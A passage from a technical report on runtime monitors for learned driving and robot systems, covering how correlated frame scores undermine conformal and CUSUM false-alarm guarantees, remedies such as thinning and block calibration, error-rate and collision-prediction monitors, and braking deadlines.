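If scores are independent, one in 3.5 million of the normal 25-frame windows described earlier crosses the threshold. If consecutive scores have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$, the standard error of the window's mean rises from 0.2 to 0.70, and about 8% of normal windows cross. At the same correlation, CUSUM with the 13.5-nat threshold meant to give one false alarm in 10 hours has at least an 8% chance of a false alarm in any 50 normal frames, or about one every half-minute at best.

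Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, measured the effect on conformal martingales. Their monitors score forecasts of the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive scores share 95 of their 96 target values, much as two consecutive images share most of their scenery. They simulated 60 runs of 20,000 steps in which nothing ever changed, with the false-alarm limit at 5%. When every score had fresh noise, the martingale crossed its threshold in 2 or 3 runs, as Ville's inequality allows. When the scores overlapped, it crossed in 58 or 59. On real records of weather, electricity use, road traffic and transformer temperature, it crossed in all 180 runs. (The real records may contain genuine changes, so the simulation is the cleaner evidence.)

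A moving window adds autocorrelation because neighbouring windows share most of their frames. Kang and Seo (2026), in *DOMIC*, reimplemented an earlier method that applies a threshold for independent observations to a moving-window statistic. The reimplemented method detected a change in every simulated record that contained no change.

There is less evidence from vehicles. *Predictive Conformal Slip Monitoring* (2026) ran a rolling conformal monitor on racing-car telemetry and found that it raised alarms too often to be useful to a driver. The paper concludes that the data violate the conformal assumption, but its 14 labelled incidents were all cars running wide, which need not involve a loss of grip. *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (2026) had better results on ordinary video, including traffic scenes, with only a small share of premature alarms, but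 it used a quality measure computed from labelled object positions, which a car on the road doesn't have.

### Evidence per frame

To use correlated scores properly, a monitor can subtract from each score the part that the previous score predicts:

$$Y_t = X_t - \rho X_{t-1}.$$

On normal frames this leaves only the fresh noise, which is independent from frame to frame and has variance $1 - \rho^2$ if the scores have variance 1. After a shift of $\delta$ standard deviations the average of $Y_t$ is only $(1-\rho)\delta$, because the previous score contains the shift too and the subtraction removes most of it. The evidence per frame is then

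$$D = \frac{(1-\rho)^2\delta^2}{2(1-\rho^2)} = \frac{\delta^2}{2}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}.$$

For a shift of one standard deviation and $\rho = 0.9$, $D$ falls from 0.5 nats to 0.026, a nineteenth of its former value. At one false alarm in 10 hours, the detection delay grows from 27 frames to about 510, or 26 seconds. A car moving at 26.9 metres a second travels almost 700 metres in that time.

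An abrupt onset shortens this. The frame before the first shifted one is still normal, so the subtraction removes none of the shift, and the first $Y_t$ has an average of $\delta$ instead of $0.1\delta$. That one frame supplies 2.6 nats, as much as the next 100 together. The delay drops to about 410 frames, or 21 seconds. For larger shifts the jump matters far more:

| Shift (standard deviations) | Independent frames | $\rho = 0.9$, steady rate only | $\rho = 0.9$, with the jump |
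|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 108 frames | 2,050 frames | 1,950 frames |
| 1 | 27 frames | 510 frames | 410 frames |
| 2 | 7 frames | 128 frames | 29 frames |
| 3 | 3 frames | 57 frames | 1 frame |

Correlation helps in the bottom row because normal scores hardly change from one frame to the next, so a sudden jump of three standard deviations stands out at once. This advantage is less dependable on a road than it appears in the table, because the edge of a shadow or a sign coming into view also makes the score jump.

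A gradual onset has no such jump. If the average score rises to one standard deviation over 100 frames, as in the earlier example, and then stays there, the 100 frames of the rise together supply about 1.2 nats of evidence. That is less than half of what the first frame alone supplies when the shift is abrupt. The alarm comes about 570 frames, or 28 seconds, after the rise begins, compared with 93 frames when the frames are independent.

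*TRIM* (2026), on a monitor for 3D object detection in driving, suggests how little extra frames can add. With the threshold set to catch 95% of failures, the false-alarm rate was 82.6% with one frame and 77.4% with eight. If the scores were normally distributed and the frames independent, eight frames would have lowered the rate to about 36%. By the same calculation, the eight frames carried as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones, though some of the shortfall could come from how the network combines them.

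### Whether a short window of fast frames is exchangeable

Cai and Koutsoukos knew that their frames were correlated. They write that a martingale run over a whole sequence would keep growing even on normal images. Their distance-based detector therefore multiplies the bets from only the latest 5, 10 or 20 frames. They argue that when the camera captures frames much faster than the scene changes, consecutive frames differ mainly by random noise, so the frames in a short window can be treated as exchangeable.

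Ten images of the same stretch of road that differ only in sensor noise are exchangeable with one another, but not with calibration frames from many different scenes. The p-values come from comparing the images with those calibration frames, so both kinds of exchangeability are needed. In the extreme case, all ten frames have the same p-value. The bet $0.5\,p^{-0.5}$ then takes the capital past 100 whenever that p-value is below about 0.1. This happens in 10% of normal scenes, but Ville's inequality would allow at most 1%. A longer window raises the rate further, to 16% with 20 frames.

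Cai and Koutsoukos had one false alarm in 108 normal episodes, using 20-frame windows and an alarm when the logarithm of the martingale exceeded 16. If the frames had been exchangeable with the calibration set, each window would have had at most a one-in-8.9-million chance of crossing that threshold. The normal episode they describe lasts 140 frames. If all 108 were that long, they would contain about 15,000 windows, and the chance of any false alarm would have been below 0.2%. One false alarm is weak evidence, but it suggests that the frames were not exchangeable. Their autoencoder detector has a similar weakness because it generates all its reconstructions from one image.

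The short window is useful in practice because an odd object stops affecting the monitor soon after it leaves the view. Cai and Koutsoukos chose their thresholds by searching over simulated episodes, so their low false-alarm counts don't depend on exchangeability. But those counts cover only about 13 minutes of normal driving, too little to show that false alarms happen less than once every few minutes.

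A faster camera doesn't help much either. At 40 frames a second, the same noise has a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring frames, and each frame supplies half as much evidence as at 20, so the total stays at about 0.53 nats a second. If the frames were independent, doubling the frame rate would double the total.

### Thinning the frames

The simplest remedy is to test only every $k$-th frame. *Conformal changepoint localization* (2026) notes that when dependence is weak, observations far enough apart often behave almost independently, but that distribution-free guarantees are hard to get unless the method accounts for the dependence.

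In the example, testing one frame a second leaves a correlation of 0.12. Ten hours contain 36,000 tested frames, so the threshold falls to 10.5 nats, and at 0.5 nats a frame the delay is 21 seconds. Ignoring the remaining correlation makes false alarms more frequent than planned, and allowing for it raises the delay to 27 seconds. Testing one frame every 2.2 seconds cuts the correlation to 0.01 but raises the delay to 43 seconds. For a shift of one standard deviation, testing one frame a second therefore adds little delay compared with using every frame. For strong, abrupt shifts it is much slower, because the monitor skips most of the frames around the jump. A shift of two standard deviations takes more than five seconds to detect, compared with 1.5 seconds when every frame is used.

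Thinning preserves the false-alarm guarantee only if the remaining frames are independent or exchangeable. In the simulation of Han and colleagues, scores 96 steps apart are independent, so keeping every 96th score restored the guarantee exactly, provided that the scoring model was correct and fixed. Camera scores have no such fixed spacing at which they become independent. On Han and colleagues' real records, a live version of the monitor, which had no formal guarantee, raised at least one false alarm in all 45 clean runs before thinning and in 10 or 11 of them afterwards, still more than 20%. When they added a sustained change, the thinned monitor raised an alarm in 43 of 45 runs. The median delay was 405 or 501 steps, depending on how soon the true values arrived, and by then the monitor had tested only four or five scores.

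### Modelling the dependence

Subtracting the predictable part of each score lets the monitor use every frame. If the model of the noise is correct, a CUSUM or GLR test on the residuals keeps its average run length and has the delays shown in the table. Ordinary tests detect the change less efficiently than they could because they are designed for the same shift in every residual, whereas the first residual contains the full shift and later ones only a tenth of it. Fan, Fearnhead and colleagues (2026) built a GLR test for this pattern in *An Efficient Likelihood Ratio Test for Online Changepoint Detection*. It also handles noise that depends on several earlier values, and its computation per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of observations.

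They tested it on three records from telecommunications equipment, each with about 800,000 measurements, and set every test to a 1% chance of a false alarm in a million steps. On the changes that both methods found, its average delays were 1.9, 1.4 and 6.4 measurements, compared with 29.3, 5.8 and 42.0 for a GLR test that assumed independence. The true change times are unknown, so delays are measured from the earlier of the two estimated onsets. The example they show contains sudden drops, where the jump helps most, so the gain would probably be smaller for fog.

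Modelling the correlation gives up the freedom from assumptions that makes conformal methods attractive. Fan and colleagues set the threshold by simulating from the fitted model and refitting it in each simulated run. This accounts for errors in the coefficients but not for choosing the wrong kind of model. When the noise was strongly correlated and the shift-free record used for fitting was short, their test detected shifts more slowly than the one that ignored the correlation. Including too few earlier values in the model did more harm than including too many. Fitting the model for a car would require enough normal driving data, and the correlation may differ between a motorway and a city street.

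Residuals can remain dependent even with a better predictor. Han and colleagues scored forecasts for one step ahead, two steps ahead and so on separately, which removes the direct overlap, but the martingale still crossed its threshold in 21 to 90 of 90 runs. A predictor that keeps learning can also adapt to the shift before enough evidence accumulates to raise an alarm. In their tests with a sustained change, an alarm based on the errors of a frozen forecasting model sounded within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs, while the same alarm never sounded when it used the errors of the model that kept adapting.

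### Calibrating on blocks

Developers can also set the threshold on correlated data instead of removing the correlation. Kang and Seo shuffle whole blocks of consecutive observations, which keeps the correlation within each block. They then compare the statistic from the original record with its values on the shuffled records. The false-alarm rate is exact if the blocks are exchangeable and their length is fixed beforehand, and close to the target when the correlation is short-range. Their method analyses complete records, but a live monitor can use the same idea by computing its window statistic on intact stretches of normal driving.

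The blocks must also come from comparable conditions. On hourly weather data, Kang and Seo's test flagged a change at 9.7% of randomly chosen dates, compared with a target of 5%. Restricting the calibration to the same season lowered the rate to 5.4%.

Once the standard errors account for the correlation between frames, the 25-frame window can no longer detect a shift of one standard deviation. The window has to grow to about 465 frames, or 23 seconds, before the expected mean reaches a threshold of five standard errors. Keeping false alarms to one in 10 hours also requires about 10 hours of normal driving for calibration, cut into separate 23-second blocks, because the number of blocks limits how low a p-value can go.

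### Calibrating on whole trajectories

The safest unit for calibration is an entire trip or task. Developers run the monitor on complete normal trajectories, record one number for each, such as its highest score, and set the threshold at a high quantile of those numbers. If a new trajectory is exchangeable with the calibration trajectories, the probability of any false alarm during it is at most a chosen $\delta_F$, however correlated its frames are. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) proves this kind of guarantee for a monitor of robot actions. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) instead calibrates on the first faulty frame of each simulated taxiing run, which limits missed faults but not false alarms.

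Limiting the probability of a false alarm to $\delta_F$ per trajectory requires at least $1/\delta_F - 1$ normal trajectories. One false alarm in 10 hours means about one in 60 ten-minute trips, so the minimum is 59 trips, again about 10 hours of driving. The guarantee holds for any statistic, even a CUSUM based on the false assumption that frames are independent. In the example, calibration would raise that CUSUM's threshold from 13.5 to a value under 200, and its average delay in detecting a one-standard-deviation shift to roughly 16 seconds.

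A single threshold for the whole trip has to exceed the highest anomaly score of nearly every normal trip, which makes alarms late on easy stretches of road. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) calls this maximum-score rule simple but conservative, and describes a time-varying threshold as an alternative. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) also uses a time-varying threshold, calibrated on whole successful runs. This approach suits a robot that repeats one task from the same starting point, but it is less suited to driving because different journeys have little in common at the same minute.

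Trajectories can also stop being exchangeable. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists changing surroundings, hardware wear and sensor drift among the causes, and recommends recalibration for long deployments. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* tests a method that keeps updating its threshold from successful episodes. The method raised false alarms in 8 to 9% of successful episodes, near its target, but in 19 to 37% under what the paper calls compound drift, when failures became frequent.

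## Watching the inputs or watching for errors

A monitor that rarely raises false alarms can still be of little use, because an alarm shows only that the inputs have changed. The network may work correctly on the changed inputs, and it may also fail on images that look ordinary and so raise no alarm. Some researchers therefore monitor the network's errors, or predict the accident itself.

### Conditions, inputs and the network

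*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts monitors by what they check. A conditions monitor checks whether the vehicle is within its operational design domain, meaning where and when its designers permit it to operate. An input monitor checks whether the input resembles the training data. A network monitor checks the network's internal values or outputs for signs that the input is outside the network's scope, the set of inputs on which it is accurate. By this definition, the conformal tests that scored photographs by a classifier's uncertainty are network monitors, although they are usually called shift detectors.

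Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind for a network that finds the runway in images taken on approach. Their conditions monitor checks that the aircraft's position and attitude, measured by other sensors, fit a normal approach. The input monitor computes the brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges in the image, and rejects the image if any of these is extreme compared with the training set. The network monitor compares values from the network's last layer for each detected runway with those recorded for correct detections in training.

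The three can disagree about a foggy approach. The aircraft is in the right place, so the conditions monitor accepts the image. The fog has washed out the picture, so the input monitor rejects it. The network still finds the runway, its last layer shows ordinary values, and the network monitor accepts. In the heaviest fog that Dario and colleagues simulated, the network was right on 71% of images, but the input monitor rejected 95% of all images. From their figures, at least 57% of the images had a correct detection that the input monitor rejected and the network monitor accepted. (Their written definition of permitted conditions excludes fog, but the data included no weather information for the conditions monitor to check.)

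An input can also resemble the training data and still fall outside the permitted range. More than a third of the original training images showed approaches outside that range, and Dario and colleagues had to remove them before training.

On 2,212 clean test images, the network was wrong on 20.2%, by a strict standard for locating the runway. The percentages below follow from their results:

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Share of rejected images that were errors |
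|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 22% |
| Inputs | 19.1% | 20% | 21% |
| Network | 10.6% | 20% | 38% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would give about 20% in the last column, so on clean images the input monitor's decisions contained almost no information about errors. Dario and colleagues call the monitors complementary because their gains nearly add up when the monitors are combined, but so would the gains of three monitors that rejected images at random. The input monitor was deliberately simple, and a more sophisticated one might have performed better. The study used separate images rather than video, so it provides no evidence about delay.

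### Whether the inputs give the earlier warning

The case for input monitors depends on two premises, that a harmful shift is visible in the inputs and that it is visible there before errors build up. If both are true, an input monitor should be able to raise an alarm before any monitor that waits for errors.

Harmless shifts make the alarm less informative, though they don't contradict either premise. Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass. Under many of these settings, the motion was very improbable given the training runs, yet the pole stayed safely upright. Changing the mass did little harm on average, while stronger gravity and certain pole lengths did more.

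Harmful shifts are also hard to identify by eye. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Aleksandr Podkopaev and Aaditya Ramdas tested a network that reads handwritten digits. They blurred the digits, drew zigzags over them or moved them within the image. Only moving them consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance of 10 percentage points, although it looks like the mildest change to a person.

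An input monitor can detect a harmful shift only if the shift changes the properties it measures. In the runway study, a medium level of frosted-glass blur almost doubled the error rate, from 20% to 39%. The input monitor rejected 19% of the blurred images, the same share as of the clean ones, and missed 85% of the errors. The blur is obvious to a person, but it seldom pushed any of the four measured properties out of range. Many errors also occur without a shift. On the clean images, 63% of the errors passed both the conditions monitor and the input monitor.

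Network monitors, by contrast, can miss most of the network's errors. Under the heaviest image noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The input monitor rejected all of them, while the network monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because it checks only the runways the network detects and has nothing to check when the network misses the runway.

The premise about timing fails for many abrupt shifts. A network that estimates distance or steering from one image at a time can make an error on the first shifted frame, for example when a misleading line painted on the road comes into view. An input monitor could at best raise an alarm on that same frame. The alarm may still come early enough to prevent an accident, but only because the car takes time to leave its lane, not because the inputs changed before the network made its error.

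Gradual shifts suit the premise better. But while the rain in Cai and Koutsoukos's tests was within the training range, the images resembled the training data, so a monitor that compares frames with that data would not be expected to raise an alarm. A monitor that compares frames with the recent past could have detected the increase, but it would also have detected increases in the episodes where the rain stayed within that range.

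Even if both premises are true, an input monitor may not be first. It needs time to accumulate evidence, about 27 frames in the standard example of a one-standard-deviation shift. If the network's estimates go badly wrong by the tenth shifted frame, a monitor that can measure those errors may raise the alarm sooner. The options differ in what they need and in when they can raise an alarm:

| What the monitor tracks | What it needs during operation | Earliest useful alarm |
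|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | Position, weather or other data from separate sensors | When a permitted limit is crossed |
| Inputs | The frames and a model of normal ones | At the first shifted frame, if the shift is strong |
| The network's internal values or outputs | Access to the network | Once the network has processed that frame |
| Error rate | Correct answers for at least some frames | After enough errors have been made and checked |
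| Predicted collision | Positions of the vehicle and obstacles, and a model of their motion | At most one prediction horizon before the collision |

### Tracking the error rate

Podkopaev and Ramdas test directly for a harmful rise in risk, which is the average of some loss. The loss might be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Before deployment, developers use labelled data to compute an upper confidence bound $U$ on the normal risk. During operation, the monitor computes a lower confidence bound $L_t$ on the current risk from the labelled frames so far. It raises an alarm when

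$$L_t > U + \varepsilon_{\text{tol}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{tol}}$ is the increase in risk that the developers will tolerate. The lower bound is valid at all times simultaneously, so the monitor can check it after every frame. If the two bounds fail with probabilities of at most $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta_S + \delta_T$. A shift that leaves the risk within the tolerance counts as normal, however strange the images look.

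The test allows the deployment data to keep changing, in which case it tracks the running risk, the average over all frames since monitoring began. This makes it slow after a long normal period. Suppose the error rate jumps from 5% to 20% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. After $n$ normal frames and $k$ shifted ones, the running risk exceeds the limit only when

$$\frac{0.05\,n + 0.20\,k}{n + k} > 0.10, \qquad \text{or} \qquad k > \frac{n}{2}.$$

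After an hour of normal driving, it takes another half-hour before there is anything to detect, even if the monitor knows every error exactly.

Starting a new test at every frame, as CUSUM does, avoids this, and Podkopaev and Ramdas note that the guarantee then applies to the average run length. Limiting false alarms to one an hour at 20 frames a second requires 11.2 nats of evidence. If the tolerated error rate is 10% and the actual rate is 20%, each frame provides about 0.044 nats on average. The delay is then about 250 frames, or 12.6 seconds, if the errors are independent and the correct answer for each frame is available immediately. If the network fails on every frame, five frames are enough. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that the expected delay is shorter when the risk rises more. An error-rate monitor therefore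 detects the most harmful shifts fastest, while an input monitor's speed depends on how conspicuous the shift is.

The main difficulty is getting the correct answers. A car may learn the true distance to an obstacle from another sensor, or from its own position a few seconds later. Podkopaev and Ramdas allow for late answers, but the wait adds directly to the detection delay.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, reduce the number of labels needed. A second model $f_p$ guesses the labels of the unlabelled inputs, and a few true labels correct its bias. In the simplest version, the estimated risk is

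$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(\tilde{x}_j), f_p(\tilde{x}_j)\big) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) - \ell\big(f(x_i), f_p(x_i)\big)\Big],$$

where $f$ is the monitored network, $\ell$ is the loss, the $\tilde{x}$s are the $N$ unlabelled inputs and the pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ are the $n$ labelled ones. The first average uses only guessed labels. The second measures how far those guesses distort the loss, so the estimate is correct on average even if the guesses are poor. Better guesses make it less noisy.

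They tested this on small photographs with gradually increasing noise, using one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step. The running risk crossed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a monitor that used only the labelled images. A monitor with no labels never raised an alarm during the test. If the images had been camera frames at 20 a second, the 160-step delay, at 16 images per step, would have lasted about two minutes. The false-alarm limit was loose, at 25%.

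In another test, a language model received questions it could not answer from step 200 on. The running risk did not cross the limit until step 280, because it averaged in the earlier, easier questions. The alarm came at about step 500.

Monitors without labels estimate the errors instead. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a model to predict the monitored network's error on each input. The predicted size of an error may be inaccurate, so they track how often the prediction exceeds a threshold. They choose the threshold using labelled data collected before deployment, so that few of the flagged inputs are harmless. The error predictor may itself be wrong after a shift, and they acknowledge that an alarm's reliability is difficult to establish without labels. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that the guarantees of label-free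 methods need assumptions that are hard to check.

### Predicting collisions of simulated race cars

Lin and colleagues predict whether the car will come too close to an obstacle, rather than predicting the network's errors. They tested the idea on two simulated cars whose networks control only the steering. One is a small-scale racing car in a square corridor 1.5 metres wide, which steers using 21 rays from a lidar, a laser range sensor. They shifted its inputs by removing three or five rays or by adding noise. The other car drives on a two-lane track, and its network was trained with one other vehicle on the road and then tested with up to five.

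The monitor predicts the car's next five states from its last five. It then takes the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle and subtracts a required distance of 0.3 metres in the corridor or 5.4 metres on the track. It raises an alarm if the result is below a margin $C_t$, which allows for prediction error.

Lin and colleagues set the margin by adaptive conformal prediction. Five steps after each prediction, the monitor knows how close the car really came and can compute how far the prediction was off. It sets $C_t$ at the $1 - \delta_t$ quantile of these past errors and updates $\delta_t$ by

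$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $e_t$ is 1 if the margin was too small for the latest known error and 0 otherwise. The target failure rate $\delta$ is 10%, and $\gamma$ is 0.005. Each failure lowers $\delta_t$, which tends to widen the margin. The monitor also saves the cases it predicted badly, and Lin and colleagues use them to train additional predictors for unfamiliar situations.

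In the table, recall is the share of violations of the required distance that the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. Timeliness is how many steps before the violation the alarm came, with a maximum of five:

| Setting | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Timeliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, no shift | No margin | 0.40 | 0.93 | 2.75 |
| Corridor, no shift | Adaptive margin | 0.90 | 0.56 | 4.50 |
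| Corridor, five rays missing | No margin | 0.48 | 1.00 | 2.91 |
| Corridor, five rays missing | Adaptive margin | 0.56 | 0.92 | 3.11 |
| Corridor, five rays missing | Adaptive margin, retrained | 0.94 | 0.76 | 4.75 |
| Corridor, strongest noise | Adaptive margin | 0.96 | 0.61 | 4.80 |
| Corridor, strongest noise | Adaptive margin, retrained | 0.98 | 0.79 | 4.89 |
| Track, up to five vehicles | Adaptive margin | 0.97 | 0.54 | 4.88 |
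| Track, up to five vehicles | Adaptive margin, retrained | 0.98 | 0.59 | 4.93 |

The retrained monitor has the best recall and timeliness under every shift, but its additional predictors had already learned from the same kind of shift, so its results show how it performs when a shift recurs. When a car loses five lidar rays for the first time, recall is 0.56. On the crowded track, about four in ten alarms were false even after retraining.

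The monitor also received the exact positions of the car, the walls and the other vehicles, an advantage it would not have on a real car. The missing rays disrupted the steering network but not the monitor's data, whereas a lidar fault on a real car could impair both. Lin and colleagues did not run an input monitor in the same simulations, so their study does not show which would have raised the alarm first. They also did not test whether five steps are enough to avoid a collision.

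Their formal guarantee holds for any shift, but only on average over time. With their settings, the margin can be too small in at most a fraction $0.1 + 21/T$ of $T$ steps. A 200-step run could therefore have up to 41 failures, including all five steps before a collision. This is a realistic concern because the measured coverage dropped suddenly at difficult places such as sharp corners.

### Failure detectors for robot policies

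A robot policy is a learned controller that turns camera images, and often a written instruction, into movements. Many policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few and then plan again, so a monitor can check a plan before the robot acts on it. Sentinel, a monitor presented in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, looks for erratic behaviour by checking whether successive plans are consistent.

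*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* presents FIPER, a monitor that combines a check on the policy's inputs with a check on its actions. To score the inputs, FIPER uses a network with fixed random weights and a second network trained to reproduce the first network's outputs on successful runs. Their outputs tend to diverge on unfamiliar inputs. To score the actions, FIPER samples many plans for the same moment and measures their entropy. A robot that can pass an obstacle on either side may produce two very different plans that are both good, so a simple measure of spread would not work.

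FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores, each summed over a short window, exceed their thresholds. This screens out harmless shifts, but it delays the alarm until the slower score crosses its threshold, and a policy that makes consistent plans for the wrong movement may never trigger the alarm. In five simulated and real environments, FIPER had the highest accuracy and the lowest detection time of the methods compared. The paper defines detection time as the time step of the alarm within the run, so a low value means the alarm came early in the task. It does not measure the delay after a shift or the lead time before a failure.

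Measuring delay requires a label for when the failure began, and most robot datasets record only whether the whole run succeeded. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, argue that the lack of such labels also harms training. An earlier detector called SAFE learned to treat every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the normal part at the start. In their examples, SAFE's alarms came well before or well after the failure began.

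Ma and colleagues went through 1,500 simulated runs frame by frame and marked when the robot first clearly departed from its task, for instance by missing an object or getting stuck. To reduce the labelling needed for training, they first train the detector on automatic signs of trouble in the planned movements, such as inconsistent plans or unusually small or large movements. They then label only the runs on which it is least certain. This improved detection both of failed runs and of the moment of failure. (For a vehicle whose motion engineers can model, reachability analysis can provide labels by computing which states lead to failure.)

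Ma and colleagues call their detector proactive because it scores each movement before the robot carries it out. But they define onset as the moment when the robot has visibly gone wrong, so an alarm at onset may still be too late to save the task. The detectors are also vulnerable to distribution shifts because they learn from a limited set of runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether training and calibrating them with deliberately altered episodes makes them more robust.

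## How much time there is before the hazard

A car travelling at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) reaches a stationary obstacle 100 metres ahead in 4 seconds. If it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, it needs 39 metres to stop. That leaves 61 metres, or 2.4 seconds at 25 metres a second, before braking has to begin. In that time the monitor has to collect evidence, the computer has to process it and the brakes have to build up force.

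For an obstacle at distance $X$, a speed $v$ and a deceleration $a$, the time left for collecting evidence is

$$d = \frac{X - v^2/(2a)}{v} - t_{\text{computing}} - t_{\text{acting}}.$$

The detection deadline is $H - w$, as defined at the start of the report, with $H = X/v$. If computing takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes need 0.3, about 2.0 seconds remain for detection, or 40 frames at 20 frames a second. A CUSUM with a threshold of 13.5 nats detects a one-standard-deviation shift in 27 independent frames on average, but about one run in nine takes more than 40 frames and misses the deadline. For a shift half as large, the average delay is 5.4 seconds, which is longer than the time available.

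The deadline is very sensitive to speed and grip. The table keeps the obstacle at 100 metres and subtracts the same 0.4 seconds:

| Speed | Dry road, braking at 8 m/s² | Wet road, braking at 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 5.3 s | 4.4 s |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 2.0 s | 0.5 s |
| 35 m/s (126 km/h) | 0.3 s | already too late |

Heavy rain can change the camera images and lengthen the braking distance at the same time, so the time available to detect a shift may be shortest when a shift is most likely.

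The calculation also needs a reliable distance. If the distance comes from the network the monitor is checking, a shift can make the deadline wrong too. In the rain episode described earlier, the network's distance error reached almost 11 metres. At 25 metres a second, an overestimate of that size makes the deadline look 0.44 seconds later than it is.

### Braking or handing over to a human

Handing over to a human adds the driver's takeover time to $t_{\text{acting}}$. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control on a motorway when there was no emergency. They took about 2 to 26 seconds. These times were longer than most earlier studies had reported, probably because the drivers had no reason to hurry.

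Even the fastest of them would have been too slow for the obstacle at 100 metres. A 2-second takeover uses all of the 2.0 seconds available, leaving no time for detection. With a 10-second takeover, the car needs about 300 metres, even with no time allowed for detection.

UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane keeping, generally requires the car to wait at least 10 seconds after asking the driver to take over before it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as slowing to a stop. The automation has to keep driving safely in the meantime. This requirement is reasonable when the car is approaching the end of a mapped road, but a learned controller may be unable to drive safely once its inputs are out-of-distribution. A handover therefore suits shifts that the monitor detects long before any hazard, while a nearby obstacle calls for automatic braking.

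### Deadlines from reachability analysis

Reachability analysis is more general than the braking formula, which covers one hazard and one direction of travel. It computes every state the vehicle could be in after each step, and the deadline is the last step before any of those states is unsafe.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Window-Based Sensor Attack Detection for Cyber-Physical Systems*, use this method against attackers who feed false readings to a sensor. Their model of the physical system is linear:

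$$x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + v_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $u_t$ is the control command and $v_t$ is a disturbance no larger than $\epsilon$. The commands must stay within a range $U$ that the actuators can deliver. After $t$ steps from $x_0$, the state lies in the set

$$A^t x_0 \;\oplus\; \bigoplus_{j=0}^{t-1} A^j B\,U \;\oplus\; \bigoplus_{j=0}^{t-1} A^j \mathcal{B}_\epsilon,$$

where $\mathcal{B}_\epsilon$ is a ball of radius $\epsilon$ and $\oplus$ means adding every member of one set to every member of the other. Computing the exact set would take too long, so the program computes only the highest and lowest value of each state variable. The resulting box contains every reachable state and some unreachable ones, so the deadline can come out too early but not too late, provided the model is right.

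Their scaled-down test car is a small example. Its speed at the next step is 0.84 times its current speed plus 0.30 times the motor command, which can range from 0 to 7.7. Speeds between 2 and 10 metres a second count as safe. Starting from 4 metres a second, the speed falls to 3.4, 2.8, 2.4, 2.02 and 1.7 if the command is zero at every step, and rises to 5.7, 7.1, 8.3, 9.3 and 10.2 if the command is always at its maximum. In both cases the car leaves the safe range at the fifth step. If disturbances are negligible, the deadline is four steps, or 0.2 seconds at 20 steps a second.

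The calculation allows for any sequence of commands, which suits both an attack and a learned controller on unfamiliar inputs, since the controller's output could be anything. Zhang and colleagues start from the latest state that has left the detection window without an alarm, to avoid using a false reading. The calculation is harder for a real car, because its dynamics are nonlinear and the unsafe region depends on other road users, whom the car may be able to locate only with the camera whose readings are in doubt.

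### Windows that shrink as the deadline nears

The detector of Zhang and colleagues compares each reading with the model's prediction and averages the differences (residuals) over a sliding window. It sets the window's length to the current deadline, up to a fixed maximum. The window is long and false alarms are rare when the vehicle is far from an unsafe state, but the window shrinks as the vehicle gets closer. Readings in the old window but not the new one would then go untested, so the detector first runs the shorter window over them.

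The experiment included 100 simulations for each combination of five systems and three kinds of attack: false values, delayed readings and replayed old readings. That makes 300 runs per system across the attacks. A run counted as having too many false alarms if its false-alarm rate exceeded a set limit, which was 10% in a related experiment.

| System | Missed deadlines, adaptive | Missed deadlines, fixed window | Too many false alarms, adaptive | Too many false alarms, fixed window |
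|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft pitch | 0 | 293 | 110 | 52 |
| Vehicle turning | 86 | 170 | 124 | 8 |
| Electrical circuit | 0 | 230 | 71 | 52 |
| Motor position | 3 | 194 | 88 | 53 |
| Quadrotor | 7 | 245 | 85 | 59 |

Overall, the adaptive window missed 6% of deadlines and the fixed window missed 75%, but the share of runs with too many false alarms was higher with the adaptive window, at 32% compared with 15%. The 10% limit on false alarms is generous, because the aircraft and turning simulations run 50 control steps a second, so a run with just under five false alarms a second would not count as having too many.

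Most of the adaptive detector's missed deadlines came from delayed readings in the turning simulation, where it missed 76 out of 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute such misses to attacks that barely affect the physical system, but the case they discuss had only three misses. They also write that the window's length limits the detection delay. This is true only if the attack raises the average residual above the threshold, which a weak attack may not do even with a short window.

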